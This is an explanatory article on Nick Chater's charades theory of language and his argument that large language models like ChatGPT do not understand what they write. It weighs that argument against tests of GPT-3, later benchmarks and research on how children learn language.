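# Nick Chater on whether large language models like ChatGPT understand language

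## Chater's theory of language and the mind

Nick Chater (born 1965) is an English cognitive scientist and professor of behavioural science at Warwick Business School. He studied psychology at Cambridge, took a doctorate at Edinburgh, and held posts at Oxford and University College London. His early work with Mike Oaksford treated everyday reasoning as probabilistic rather than strictly logical, and in 2023 he won the Rumelhart Prize, an award in cognitive science. His book *The Mind Is Flat* (2018) is about thought in general, and *The Language Game* (2022), written with the Cornell psychologist Morten Christiansen, is about where language comes from. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, interviewers asked Chater about it, and in early 2023 he answered that it is an astonishing piece of engineering with no understanding of what it writes. His answer draws on a theory of what people do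 when they talk, which he had developed over many years.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable settings called parameters. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word or word fragment. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the parameters to make the correct fragment slightly more probable, then repeats this across a vast body of text. Chater (2023), in *How could we make a social robot?*, writes that models like OpenAI's GPT-3 have about 100 billion parameters and are trained on nearly all the text on the web. To write, the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers usually train the model further, often using people's ratings of its answers, so that it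 follows instructions.

### Language as charades

In charades, one player conveys the title of a film or book by gesture alone while the others guess. Chater's favourite example, which he went through on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, apparently in early 2023, is *King Kong*. The player might imitate a gorilla, sketch the outline of the Empire State Building in the air and swat at imaginary aeroplanes. None of these gestures has an agreed meaning, so the partner has to work out what the player means and may well guess the wrong film, such as *Psycho*.

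Chater is interested in the next round. If the gorilla gesture worked once, the same pair will use it again when a title involves an ape or a tall building, and will then vary it. Within half an hour they have a small set of private signals. As Chater describes it, repetition makes the gesture simpler and more stylised, while its meaning widens to include other film monsters, primates, perhaps even kings. Chater and Christiansen think languages grew this way and still do. On their charades account, speakers improvise clues to what they mean, and clues that work become conventions through reuse.

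A clue in charades works only if the players share the knowledge needed to interpret it. Chater and Christiansen (2023), in *From the pragmatics of charades to the creation of language*, describe a player who peers through an imaginary magnifying glass and then bays like a dog. A partner can work out that the title is *The Hound of the Baskervilles* only if they connect magnifying glasses with Sherlock Holmes and know that the hound belongs to a Holmes story.

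Chater contrasts all this with the view that language is a code. On that view, a speaker encodes a finished thought in words and the listener decodes the same thought, much as one computer sends a file to another. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed a psychological version, in which people think in an inner "language of thought" that is more precise than English or Danish. Claude Shannon supplied the mathematics of sending messages down a channel, though Chater points out that Shannon doubted his theory was a good model of language, since it deliberately left out meaning.

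Chater argues that ordinary talk does not work like a good code, which should give each signal a stable meaning in every situation. In his example, someone at a workbench who says "pass me the mallet" needs no definition that sorts all possible objects into mallets and non-mallets, because the listener only has to pick the right one of three things on the table. He also argues that if language were a code, anyone who had learned it would find communication easy, whereas people are often misunderstood. This second argument is weaker, because a sender with a flawless code can still send the wrong message.

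The book also uses the image of a "communicative iceberg" to show how much the listener adds. Christiansen explained it on the podcast with a well-known six-word story: "For sale. Baby shoes. Never worn." Most readers immediately imagine a dead child and grieving parents, perhaps too poor to keep the shoes, although the words mention no child, death or poverty. The words are the tip of the iceberg, and below the waterline are the general knowledge, social norms and empathy that a reader needs to interpret them. Chater added that a decoder on a computer network must recover what the sender put in without inventing anything, while a human listener has to infer most of the message.

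Single words depend just as much on the listener. Christiansen and Chater list some of the things that English speakers call "light", including a room, a meal, an infantry battalion, a machine gun, a shade of red and a beer. Loose and often metaphorical links connect these uses, but no property is common to all light things. The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who compared the uses of a word to the resemblances within a family. Chater says that asking for the word's core meaning is "just the wrong question". In his view, the lack of a common property causes so little trouble because people make similar leaps. Nearly everyone matches a heavy stone with a gruff voice and a light one with a high voice, so a speaker can apply "light" to voices or wine and expect listeners to understand.

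Grammar has the same origin on this account, which is why Chater and Christiansen reject universal grammar, Noam Chomsky's hypothesis that the basic structure of grammar is innate. Christiansen's example is "going to", which originally described movement towards a place. It came to mark the future, as in "I'm going to eat at seven", because people generally go somewhere to do something. Many small shifts like this produce patterns, but never a tidy system. Chater noticed, for example, that in British English both the weather and a person can be chilly, but only the weather can be nippy.

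Most of these examples are compatible with the code view. A common position in linguistics is that the listener first decodes the literal meaning and then adjusts it to fit the context. Chater makes the stronger claim that inference comes first and conventions grow out of it. Distinguishing between the two views requires a situation in which there is no code to start from.

### A signal that reverses its meaning

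A few such situations have occurred in history. When James Cook's expedition landed in Tierra del Fuego in 1769, two local men stepped forward, held out sticks and threw them aside. Cook's party took this as a sign of peace, and the two sides were soon exchanging gifts. In *Instantaneous Conventions*, Misyak, Noguchi and Chater (2016) start with this encounter, then reproduce the problem in a computer game.

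Two players see the same simulated scene from opposite sides. The scene has three boxes, each holding either a banana, which both players want, or a scorpion, which both want to avoid. Only the sender can see inside the boxes, and only the receiver can open them, using one axe per box. The sender can communicate only by placing a white token on a box. Shadows on the ground show how many bananas and scorpions there are, but not which box holds which. In some rounds, a wall hides the shadows from the receiver, and the sender can see that it does.

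The researchers varied the number of tokens, bananas and axes (one or two of each) and whether there was a wall, which made 16 kinds of round. Twenty-two Warwick undergraduates each played 64 rounds, half as sender and half as receiver, with a new random and anonymous partner every time. After each round both players watched the chosen boxes open.

With one banana and one token, senders marked the banana at least 95% of the time. When there were two bananas, one scorpion and one token, marking a banana would point the receiver to only one of them. Marking the scorpion could win both, provided the receiver realised that the token now meant "avoid this one". For this to work, the receiver had to know that there were two bananas and have two axes to use.

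A second experiment removed the chance to learn from a partner. Sixteen new students placed tokens in one session, and on another day sixteen others looked at those placements and chose boxes. Nobody found out whether a choice had succeeded. The boxes always held two bananas and one scorpion. The table gives the share of rounds on which senders marked the scorpion.

| Tokens | Axes | Receiver can see the shadows | Sensible signal | Scorpion marked, live game | Scorpion marked, no feedback |
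|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Mark both bananas | about 2% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | Yes | Mark the scorpion | 91% | 56% |
| 1 | 2 | No | Mark a banana | 48% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Mark a banana | 32% | 38% |

In the live game, the same token on the same kind of box could mean "open this" on one round and "don't open this" on the next. Marking the scorpion, and reading the mark that way, was the most common response on the first round where it made sense, so players did not develop the habit gradually. Misyak and colleagues argue that this is hard to reconcile with theories in which people learn what a signal means by tracking what it usually goes with. They propose instead that players use joint inference, with both working out which convention is most sensible given what they both know. Chater later described this as virtual bargaining, in which each player imagines the rule they would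 have agreed on if they could have talked beforehand, and follows it.

The results only partly fit the theory. When the wall hid the shadows, the receiver could not know that there were two bananas, so a mark on the scorpion was likely to mislead. Senders in the live game still put it there on nearly half of those rounds. In the version without feedback, the reversal was much weaker. Receivers opened both unmarked boxes only 45% of the time when they should have, and they followed the reversed rule about as often when they had a single axe and no reason to. About 72% of participants in that version used the reversed signal at least once, so people do have the ability, but live play probably improves it a good deal.

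It is also unclear how far the results of a game with tokens apply to words. The players already shared a great deal, since they were fluent English speakers from one university and had been told that they were on the same side. Misyak and colleagues see a parallel in words that mean opposite things in different settings, as when a cook dusts a cake and a cleaner dusts a trophy. The parallel is suggestive, but "dust" has two well-established uses that a listener could have memorised. The experiment does show that people can settle on a convention with no existing code to build on, and can reverse it moments later.

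### The now-or-never bottleneck

All this inference has to happen very fast. Christiansen and Chater (2015), in *The Now-or-Never bottleneck*, start from how quickly people forget what they have just heard. People who hear four or five unrelated noises, such as beeps and clunks, at roughly the speed of speech struggle to report even the order. If they hear more, they lose the whole sequence. According to Christiansen, the raw trace of a sound fades within about a tenth of a second, and English speakers produce around 150 words a minute. *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* puts speech at five or six syllables a second. At that rate, a listener who heard only unconnected syllables would run out of memory in about a second.

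Listeners cope by grouping sounds into a word, such as "tiger", before the next sounds overwrite them. Few people can hold seven or eight unrelated words in memory, so listeners also group words into phrases, and phrases into a sense of what the speaker means. They have to do each step immediately because they can't hear the sounds again. Christiansen and Chater conclude that listeners must use everything they know to predict what is coming and interpret it correctly the first time. Someone who can't do this, such as a learner following a fast conversation in a new language, may catch one word and miss the rest.

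The same memory limit applies to speaking. A speaker who planned a whole sentence down to its 80 or so speech sounds could not hold the plan in memory. Chater and Christiansen therefore argue that people begin with a rough idea of what they want to say and fill in the words just before they need them. Conversation also leaves little time to plan. Christiansen says the average gap between speakers is about 250 milliseconds, while naming a picture of a cat takes about 600. People must therefore start preparing a reply before the other person has finished.

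Endress and Katzir (2016), in *Linguistics, cognitive psychology, and the now-or-never bottleneck*, question the premise that language is lost for good unless people process it at once. They point out that children can remember a word a month after encountering it once. This is a fair warning against treating all memory as fleeting, but it is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that memory for raw sound is fleeting, since a child who remembers a word has already grouped its sounds into a word.

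### The flat mind

Chater thinks people improvise their thoughts as well as their sentences. In *The Mind Is Flat* he argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs, motives and desires to consult when they explain themselves, though common sense and much of psychology assume they do. If a woman is asked why she left her job, he thinks she puts together a reason as she answers, out of whatever she remembers and notices at that moment, just as a charades player improvises a gorilla. Her next explanation may draw on this one, which is how she comes to seem consistent to herself and others. Chater compares talking to playing the saxophone, where the player can't explain what he is going to play until he has played it.

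## Whether ChatGPT understands what it writes

Chater's fullest spoken remarks on ChatGPT come in the last ten minutes of his early 2023 appearance on The Jim Rutt Show. He was astounded that such a model could write stories and computer code, and he suspected that its makers were surprised too. But he thought the model worked by cutting, pasting and mutating language already on the web, and that it understood nothing about the world.

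One of Chater's examples, which also appears in *The Language Game*, is a story about Twitter that the artist Mario Klingemann generated in the style of the Victorian humorist Jerome K. Jerome. Klingemann gave GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT, only Jerome's name, a title and the opening word. In the resulting story, the narrator goes to the seaside and finds the whole place "twittering like a starling-cage". Chater found the first paragraph funny and well done, though the story loses coherence as it goes on. He thought the model had blended bits of Jerome with the web's many discussions of Twitter, without knowing what Twitter is or who Jerome was.

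His other example was a set of nonsense questions. The model correctly answers that a spider has eight eyes, but it also gives a number when asked how many eyes a foot has, where a person would object that feet don't have eyes. The questions come from a test that the computer scientist Kevin Lacker ran on GPT-3 in July 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. In his 2023 paper on social robots, Chater credits Lacker and calls GPT-3's apparent skill "something of a mirage". He adds in a footnote that GPT-4 has just come out and that the same points probably apply to it and to later models.

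Chater makes two claims, one about how the model produces text and one about what its mistakes reveal. On the podcast, Rutt added a third, that the model has no grounding in knowledge of the world. The evidence for each claim is different, though people often treat the three as one.

### Reusing old text

People reuse old text as well. On the charades account, a language consists of signals that worked before, and Stefan Huyghe reports in his review of Christiansen and Chater's book that small recycled chunks make up at least half of what adults say. Chater also allows in his paper that people may partly rely on shallow statistical computations like those in GPT-3 when they reuse conventions. So by his own theory, recombining old material can't separate speakers who understand from those who don't. Chater thinks the difference lies in the one-off inventions people make when no existing convention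 will do.

"Cutting and pasting" is also ambiguous. If it means that the model stitches together passages that somebody else wrote, that would be good evidence against understanding. But it could mean only that the model builds new text out of familiar words and patterns, as every English speaker does. The Twitter story fits the second description better, because Jerome died in 1927 and left no passage about Twitter for GPT-3 to copy. GPT-3 had to produce a joke that suited both the company's name and a Victorian seaside holiday.

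Still, GPT-3's correct answers can be weak evidence of understanding. In *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, Lacker looked for questions so mundane that no web page would answer them, and asked five times which of two objects is heavier. GPT-3 correctly chose an elephant over a mouse, a toaster over a mouse, a can of soda over a paper clip and a car over a football player. Its one mistake was to say that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. But it named the second object every time, so a program that always did that would have got the same score.

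Newer systems have done things that are much harder to explain away. In November 2026, mathematicians obtained an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions a version of the generalised hypothesis in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Nobody could have pasted this proof together from earlier proofs of the hypothesis, because generations of mathematicians had failed to find one. Its ingredients may all have been known, but that is true of many proofs by people.

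The proof rules out the stitching version of Chater's claim for the best current systems. It doesn't show that he was wrong about the ChatGPT of early 2023, which was a far weaker system. It also doesn't settle by itself whether the current systems understand what they write, since a sceptic can reply that a powerful search, with a checker to reject the failures, might reach a proof without understanding it. But a sceptic who says this has to explain what understanding a piece of mathematics involves beyond being able to find out what follows from what.

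### Whether words need a world

One answer is that understanding requires grounding, a connection between words and the things they are about. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made the classic argument for this in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad concluded that at least some words must get their meaning from an ability to recognise things through the senses, and that other words can then build on those. A model trained only on text would be in the same position as the learner, however much text it was trained on.

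Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied to this line of thought in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relationships to other concepts. Many words refer to nothing in the world, and people can use a word competently without encountering the thing it names. Text contains a good deal of information about these relationships, so a model could learn them by learning to predict text. On this view, a model that connects Twitter with users, posts, followers and arguments has learned some of what most people know about Twitter, though it would lack whatever comes from having used the site.

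The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from what ChatGPT does in use, such as answering questions and making suggestions. Answering a question normally requires understanding it, and understanding implies having knowledge and beliefs. They therefore conclude that ChatGPT understands language in the full sense. They reject the argument that it can't because it is "just" predicting words, since describing people as neurons firing would make them sound just as mindless.

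Cappelen and Dever assume that ChatGPT answers questions, rather than just producing text that looks like answers. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) urges caution here, recommending that people who are tempted to say a model "knows" or "believes" something repeatedly remind themselves how the system works. *Large Language Models* (2023) takes a pragmatist view, drawing on the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Richard Rorty, and treats understanding as something people attribute to a speaker. The central question is whether facts about how a model works can show that it doesn't understand, even when it performs well. If they can, critics need to say which facts show this, and why the corresponding facts about brains don't show that people lack understanding too.

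Chater's written case doesn't rest on grounding. His 2023 paper reports the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's argument that objections of this kind are "currently unproven", then moves on to other objections without accepting or rejecting hers. His theory of meaning also gives him little reason to side with Harnad. Suppose two archenemies play the game with bananas and scorpions. Each knows what a token on a box would mean if they were cooperating, even though both expect it to be a trick. Chater concludes that a signal can have a clear meaning without any reliable causal link or correlation with the world. One could infer from this, though Chater hasn't said so, that a system could in principle understand words without the sensory links that Harnad requires.

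The dispute has also changed because leading models now learn from images as well as text. This gives them at least some of the connection that Harnad wanted, though they are worse at interpreting images than at writing.

### How many eyes a foot has

Lacker began his test with a short prompt that OpenAI recommended for questions and answers. It contained five sensible questions about topics such as American presidents and the World Series, each with a confident, correct answer. Software then added Lacker's question to the end, and GPT-3 continued the text. It answered that a foot has two eyes, that the sun and a blade of grass have one each, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, GPT-3 answered that it did.

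GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and the prompt contained no sign that the person answering would ever object to a question. Lacker warned that a different prompt could change the results drastically. Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, soon added an introduction describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, with two examples of nonsense. GPT-3 then started rejecting nonsense questions.

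*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a longer test of the same idea. Its author gave GPT-3 a list of example questions, six of them nonsense, and then asked new ones. GPT-3 now answered "yo be real" to questions about the foot's eyes and a pencil's kidneys, but still answered that a chicken has two eyes and a spider has eight. The last row of the table gives the number of questions that the author asked but left out of the final score.

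| Kind of question | Example | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | What is the capital of California? | 10 of 10 |
| Less common or more complicated | Why do humans need to sleep? | 8 of 10 |
| Physically impossible | Can I walk to Mars? | 6 of 6 |
| Sensible but unknowable | What have I got in my pocket? | 5 of 10 |
| Nonsense | How much does red weigh? | 14 of 15 |
| Sensible, but worded like a nonsense example | Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows? | 2 of 8 |

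"Correctly" here means only that GPT-3 could tell whether the question made sense. Its answer could still be false, as when it answered that a person can walk to Mars. GPT-3 got a perfect score on common facts only after the author added two sensible questions beginning with "how" to the examples. Every earlier example beginning with "how" had been nonsense, which is apparently why GPT-3 first classified a question about how a hard drive works as nonsense.

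The result undercuts Chater's use of the foot question. If GPT-3 could reject the question once told that it was allowed to, its earlier answer doesn't show that it couldn't tell sense from nonsense. But the bottom row of the table is evidence against GPT-3's understanding. After a nonsense example that mentioned rainbows and Hawaii, GPT-3 rejected three sensible questions about rainbows in Hawaii. It also rejected a question about where people learn to play the piano, after an example about rocks learning the piano. A person who understood why the examples were nonsense would be unlikely to make these mistakes.

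The computer scientist Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and ran an experiment to test this (Davis, 2022). His suspicion fits the failures with rainbows and pianos, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3 accepted a question like whether a bulldozer fits inside a breadbox. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, written later in the same debate, describes GPT-3 as a simulator that plays whatever character the prompt suggests. A commenter there objected that people write "I don't know" on the web all the time, so the training text can't be the whole reason GPT-3 rarely wrote it. The commenter also noted that ChatGPT still often made things up, despite further training that should have discouraged it.

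The foot question supports a narrower conclusion than Chater's. GPT-3 didn't flag nonsense unless prompted to, and when prompted it often relied on surface resemblance. That was a serious weakness in one model in 2020. The linguist Radim Lacina, reviewing Christiansen and Chater's book in 2025, pointed out that it proved little about later models, and that the AI available in 2025 would easily cope with the book's examples.

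Deliberate trick questions are a harder test of the same kind of carelessness. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions of this sort, along with others about space, time and social situations. Nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, scored 81.9%, and the SimpleBench team has since crossed out its statement that people outperform every model. Because the human sample was so small, the safest conclusion is that the best models and ordinary people now do about equally well.

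*Humanity's First Exam* tests for failures on even easier questions. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that people find simple, some in plain text and others about pictures. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family has one original and three variants with different wording, objects or layout. Researchers can therefore check whether a model that gets one question right can also answer similar ones.

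The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required correct answers on every try and all four versions, the same five averaged 85.8%. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Another model scored 80 percentage points lower when it had to get a family of questions right consistently than when it had to get it right at least some of the time.

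Inconsistency of this kind gives Chater better evidence than the foot question did, because someone who understands how to count mugs should still be able to count them after they move. However, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. Most of the remaining errors seem to come from misperceiving the picture, as a person with poor eyesight would, so they are little evidence of whether a model understands the question.

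### Making up a signal together

None of these tests measures what matters most in Chater's theory. If language is charades, understanding someone means working out what they are trying to convey at that moment, using whatever signals are available. According to Lacina, *The Language Game* concludes that GPT-3 imitates language charades without playing them. Chater's 2023 paper is blunter about large language models: "They are not, indeed, attempting to communicate at all."

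The paper explains what he thinks is missing by describing two colleagues at a conference who understand each other's gestures without having learned any rule for what they mean. A woman in a crowded room sees a colleague arrive. She waves, points to her own name badge and then points through the crowd. The colleague understands that the registration desk is over there and heads towards it. If the room were empty and the desk in plain sight, the same gesture would look like a rather officious order to go and register. A colleague who had already registered could hold up her conference pack, which would mean something like "thanks, I've been".

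Chater again explains this by virtual bargaining, which Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, proposed as a general theory of social decisions. Imagining an agreement spares people the circular reasoning in which each person's choice depends on predicting the other's. It works only if both imagine the same agreement, so they have to rely on what they both know, and know that they both know. The woman can point at her badge because it is obvious to both of them that conferences have registration desks and that badges come from there.

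Chater argues that machines lack this ability and doubts that more training data would supply it. There is no huge collection of gestures and responses to learn from, and people can handle situations without earlier examples. A machine would also need to judge what it has in common with a human partner, without having had a human body or upbringing. He thinks this would require capturing human knowledge and reasoning "pretty much in total", and that AI in 2023 was "very far indeed" from a genuinely social robot.

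Chater states clearly what is missing, but he derived this from his theory and didn't test a model. Parts of his account look weaker than others. He notes that researchers have written a program that does virtual bargaining in the banana-and-scorpion game, so a computer can do this reasoning when the shared knowledge is small and fixed. Open-ended knowledge is the hard part, but the web is full of evidence about what people take for granted, including how conferences work. His remark about not attempting to communicate fits GPT-3, which only continued text, better than it fits a chatbot whose developers trained it on people's ratings of its replies. Those ratings depend on how a person responds to the reply, although getting a high rating is a different goal from being understood.

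The theory also suggests a direct test of whether models can build new conventions with a partner. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tried a simple version in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025). They created groups of 24 to 200 copies of a language model and repeatedly paired them at random. Each member of a pair picked a name from a shared list and received a reward if the names matched or a penalty if they didn't. The copies could remember only their own recent rounds and had no information about the group as a whole, but the groups still came to agree on a single name.

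So models can arrive at a convention that nobody gave them. But the names didn't stand for anything, and a player could succeed by repeating whatever had worked recently. Misyak and colleagues designed the banana game to show that people can do more. Its players reversed the meaning of a token as soon as the situation required it.

In *Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024), Yilun Hua and Yoav Artzi tested models on a game closer to charades. A speaker describes one of several pictures and a listener picks it out, over many rounds with the same pictures. People quickly shorten their descriptions. For example, a long phrase about a figure who seems to be skating with both arms out becomes "the skater". The models could often follow a partner who did this. As speakers, they kept giving full descriptions, and only some, such as GPT-4, became briefer after very explicit instructions. In 2025 Hua,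 Artzi and a co-author trained models on examples of people forming conventions, and the models got noticeably better at it.

Similarly, GPT-3 could do more with nonsense when told to than it did unprompted. The unprompted behaviour matters more for Chater's purposes, because nobody at the conference tells the colleague to start interpreting badges. The models in these studies are also well behind those of late 2026. A better test would pair a current model with a stranger in a new version of the banana game that isn't described in its training text, and check whether the model reverses the signal on the first round where that makes sense. The model should also hold back when its partner can't see enough to follow, which the Warwick students managed only about half the time.

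## How children and language models learn language

Chater and Christiansen compare a child learning to talk to someone joining a game of charades that has been running for centuries. The other players already share thousands of conventions, and the newcomer has to pick them up while playing. On The Jim Rutt Show, Chater said that children first learn small, isolated patterns that work in particular situations, then gradually connect them. He thinks the exceptions found in every language are left over from this piecemeal start.

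In the best-known version of universal grammar, the genes supply the structure of language along with a set of switches, and the child listens to find out how to set them. One switch determines whether speakers can leave out pronouns, as Italians do when they say "parlo" for "I speak". Chater objects that such an orderly system makes the exceptions hard to explain.

The meanings children first give to words can be as patchy as their grammar. In about 1987, when Chater was a graduate student in Edinburgh, he heard the psychologist Susan Carey say that young children use "alive" and "dead" quite differently from adults. He and Mike Oaksford found this hard to believe, so they asked Oaksford's daughter, who was five or six. She said that a car isn't alive unless it is moving, and that the television was alive when it was on. She thought the sun was alive too, though she wasn't sure about night-time.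 She explained all this clearly, and her odd meanings didn't stop her communicating perfectly well.

Christiansen also described a laboratory study of children who could use a new word in the moment but didn't know it later. He didn't name the study, but it was probably Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson's *Fast Mapping but Poor Retention by 24-Month-Old Infants* (2008). They showed two-year-olds some familiar objects and an unfamiliar one, then asked for something with a made-up name. The children were very good at choosing the unfamiliar object, but five minutes later they were very poor at finding it again by name. Christiansen argued that they had solved a problem without learning a word. The children did remember some names when the experimenter also showed them the object and named it directly, so whether a child remembers a word depends a lot on how they first meet it.

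Chater is more generous to the girl than to GPT-3. He treats her answers as a sign of how well people manage with rough meanings, but treats the model's answer about a foot's eyes as a sign that it understood nothing. One possible justification is that her answers followed a rule, roughly that things are alive while they are doing something, which she could apply to new cases and defend.

### Whether grammar has to be innate

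Chater thinks people inherit an unusual ability to manage long, nested sequences of actions, such as cooking dinner, and that language uses this ability. He rejects only a genetic endowment for language itself. One of his arguments is that the ancestors of native Australians and Europeans separated 40,000 or 50,000 years ago, yet a baby from either population can learn any language equally well. That shouldn't be so if genes had been adapting to local languages.

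This is a good argument against Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom, who proposed that genes and language gradually evolved together. It is a weak argument against Chomsky, who thinks the ability to build grammatical structure appeared about 100,000 years ago, because everyone would then have inherited it before the populations separated.

Christiansen used language models to argue more directly against innate grammar. He told Rutt that whatever GPT-3 or ChatGPT writes is grammatical, and called this an "existence proof" that a learner can acquire grammar at a human level from experience alone. Chater was in the conversation, but the argument is Christiansen's, who set it out with Pablo Contreras Kallens and Ross Deans Kristensen-McLachlan in *Large Language Models Demonstrate the Potential of Statistical Learning in Language* (2023). The three accept that models have clear limits in meaning and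 in conversation, and claim only that models produce human-like grammar without having a grammar built in.

A single network that learned grammar from examples, without prior knowledge of what grammars are like, would disprove the claim that no learner can do so. It would not show whether children learn this way too. Chater had argued against the same claim sixteen years earlier, using mathematics.

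### Learning from what people do say

Children hear many examples of what people do say, known as positive evidence, and seem to learn language without anyone telling them what they can't say. English speakers shorten "is" in "he's taller than she is", so a child might conclude that "is" can always be shortened. Nothing the child hears will contradict this rule, yet children find out that nobody says "he is taller than she's". Some linguists concluded that the restriction must be innate. Many cognitive scientists also cited E. Mark Gold's 1967 proof that, for many classes of languages, no learner can be guaranteed to identify the right language from positive examples alone.

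In *'Ideal learning' of natural language* (2007), Chater and Vitányi replied with an imaginary learner that prefers the shortest description of everything it has heard. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) gives a toy example in which the whole language consists of "Hi!" and "Bye!" in strict alternation. One grammar allows either word at any point with equal probability, so recording each word takes one binary digit, or bit. A stricter grammar requires the words to alternate, and once that rule is stated, recording them takes no further bits.

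Suppose the loose grammar takes 20 bits to write down and the strict one 60. After 40 words the two descriptions are equally long, and from the 41st word the strict one is shorter. The learner drops the loose grammar without being corrected, because the extra sequences it allows don't turn up. The restriction on "she's" works the same way. It makes the grammar longer but slightly shortens the description of the sentences people say, and with enough sentences the total description becomes shorter.

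To show that this works for whole languages, Chater and Vitányi turn everything people say into a string of 0s and 1s and ask the learner for the probability that the next digit is 0. They then use a theorem that Ray Solomonoff published in 1978:

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

- μ (the Greek letter mu) stands for the true probabilities of everything people might say. Chater and Vitányi assume only that some computer program, fed with random coin flips, could generate speech with these probabilities.
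- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that does so.
- s₁ is the learner's expected squared error on the first digit, s₂ on the second, and so on. The error is the gap between the learner's probability and the true one.
- ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, so the multiplier is about 0.347.

The left side is an infinite sum of errors and the right side is a fixed number, so large errors must eventually become rare. The proof depends on the learner combining every possible program as a hypothesis, with a weight that halves for each extra bit of length. The true program therefore starts with a weight of at least 2^(−K(μ)), and its weight grows relative to that of any program that predicts worse.

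Suppose the shortest program for English is a million bits long, the size of a text file of about 20,000 words. The total squared error then can't exceed about 347,000. A learner that gives the next digit a probability of 0.6 when the true probability is 0.7 is off by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the total. On average, it can make errors this large on at most 34.7 million digits. At five digits per character and six characters per word, including the space, that is about 1.2 million words. An error of 0.01 adds only a hundredth as much, so the learner could make errors of that size for about 116 million words.

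The figure of a million bits is invented, and the real one could be far higher. Chater and Vitányi point out that predicting speech this well requires more than phonology and grammar, because what people say also depends on what they mean and what they know about the world. K(μ) has to cover all of that. Chater and Vitányi also prove that a learner who predicts well enough can judge which sentences are grammatical.

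Chater and Vitányi's learner makes calculations that no computer could carry out, and it can have as much input as it needs. They therefore conclude that what people say contains the information needed to learn a language, without claiming that a child could extract it. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), which disputes Piantadosi's use of the result, adds that Chater and Vitányi escape Gold's conclusion by requiring success only when a computable random process produces the sentences. That requirement seems reasonable, since parents don't choose their sentences to mislead. The paper also objects that learning this way still wouldn't be feasible, which is a more serious limitation.

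The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about neural networks either. GPT-3 also learned by prediction, but its training didn't search through every possible program. Unlike the theorem's learner, though, neural networks can actually be run. In 2013 Hsu and colleagues wrote that engineers' systems were still very far from learning a language from exposure alone, though progress suggested there might be no barrier in principle. Ten years later, Christiansen could point to a system that had learned to write grammatical English.

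### Doing it with a child's share of words

Christiansen conceded on the podcast that models get "loads and loads of experience", far more than people do. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on interviews in *MIT Technology Review*, reports the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank's estimate that a toddler needs 10 to 30 million words before producing sentences. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion word fragments, or roughly 225 billion words, which is between 7,500 and 22,500 times as much as the toddler needs. Later models have had many times more. A defender of universal grammar can reply that innate knowledge is what lets a child manage with so little.

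The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests this by limiting training data to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. One test uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. The 2024 winner, Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel's GPT-BERT, was right about 86% of the time after training on 100 million words and about 81% after 10 million, compared with 50% for guessing. On similar pairs that tested knowledge of the world, even the version trained on 100 million words scored below 60%. Training on as many words as a child encounters seems to teach a model a good deal of grammar but very little about the world.

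Frank is less impressed by small models. He said that when you train GPT-2 on 30 million words, "you get a nonsense generator; you don't ...". A small model can pick the better of two sentences and still write nonsense, because picking is much easier than composing a sensible sentence. Many entrants also made up for the shortage of text by training their models on it repeatedly. The organisers limited entrants to ten passes through the text in the 2025 round.

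BabyLM models still have an advantage over babies, who must find the words in continuous sound. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) studied this earlier stage in *The Richness of Experience*. They recorded 15 American families at home for 12 to 14 hours a day during a child's first 1,000 days, and built a separate model for each of eight children from the 6 to 27 million words spoken around that child. The models started with no information about speech sounds or word boundaries. One part learned to divide speech into units of 20 milliseconds, and another learned to predict the next unit. When a sequence became reliably predictable, software added it to the model's dictionary.

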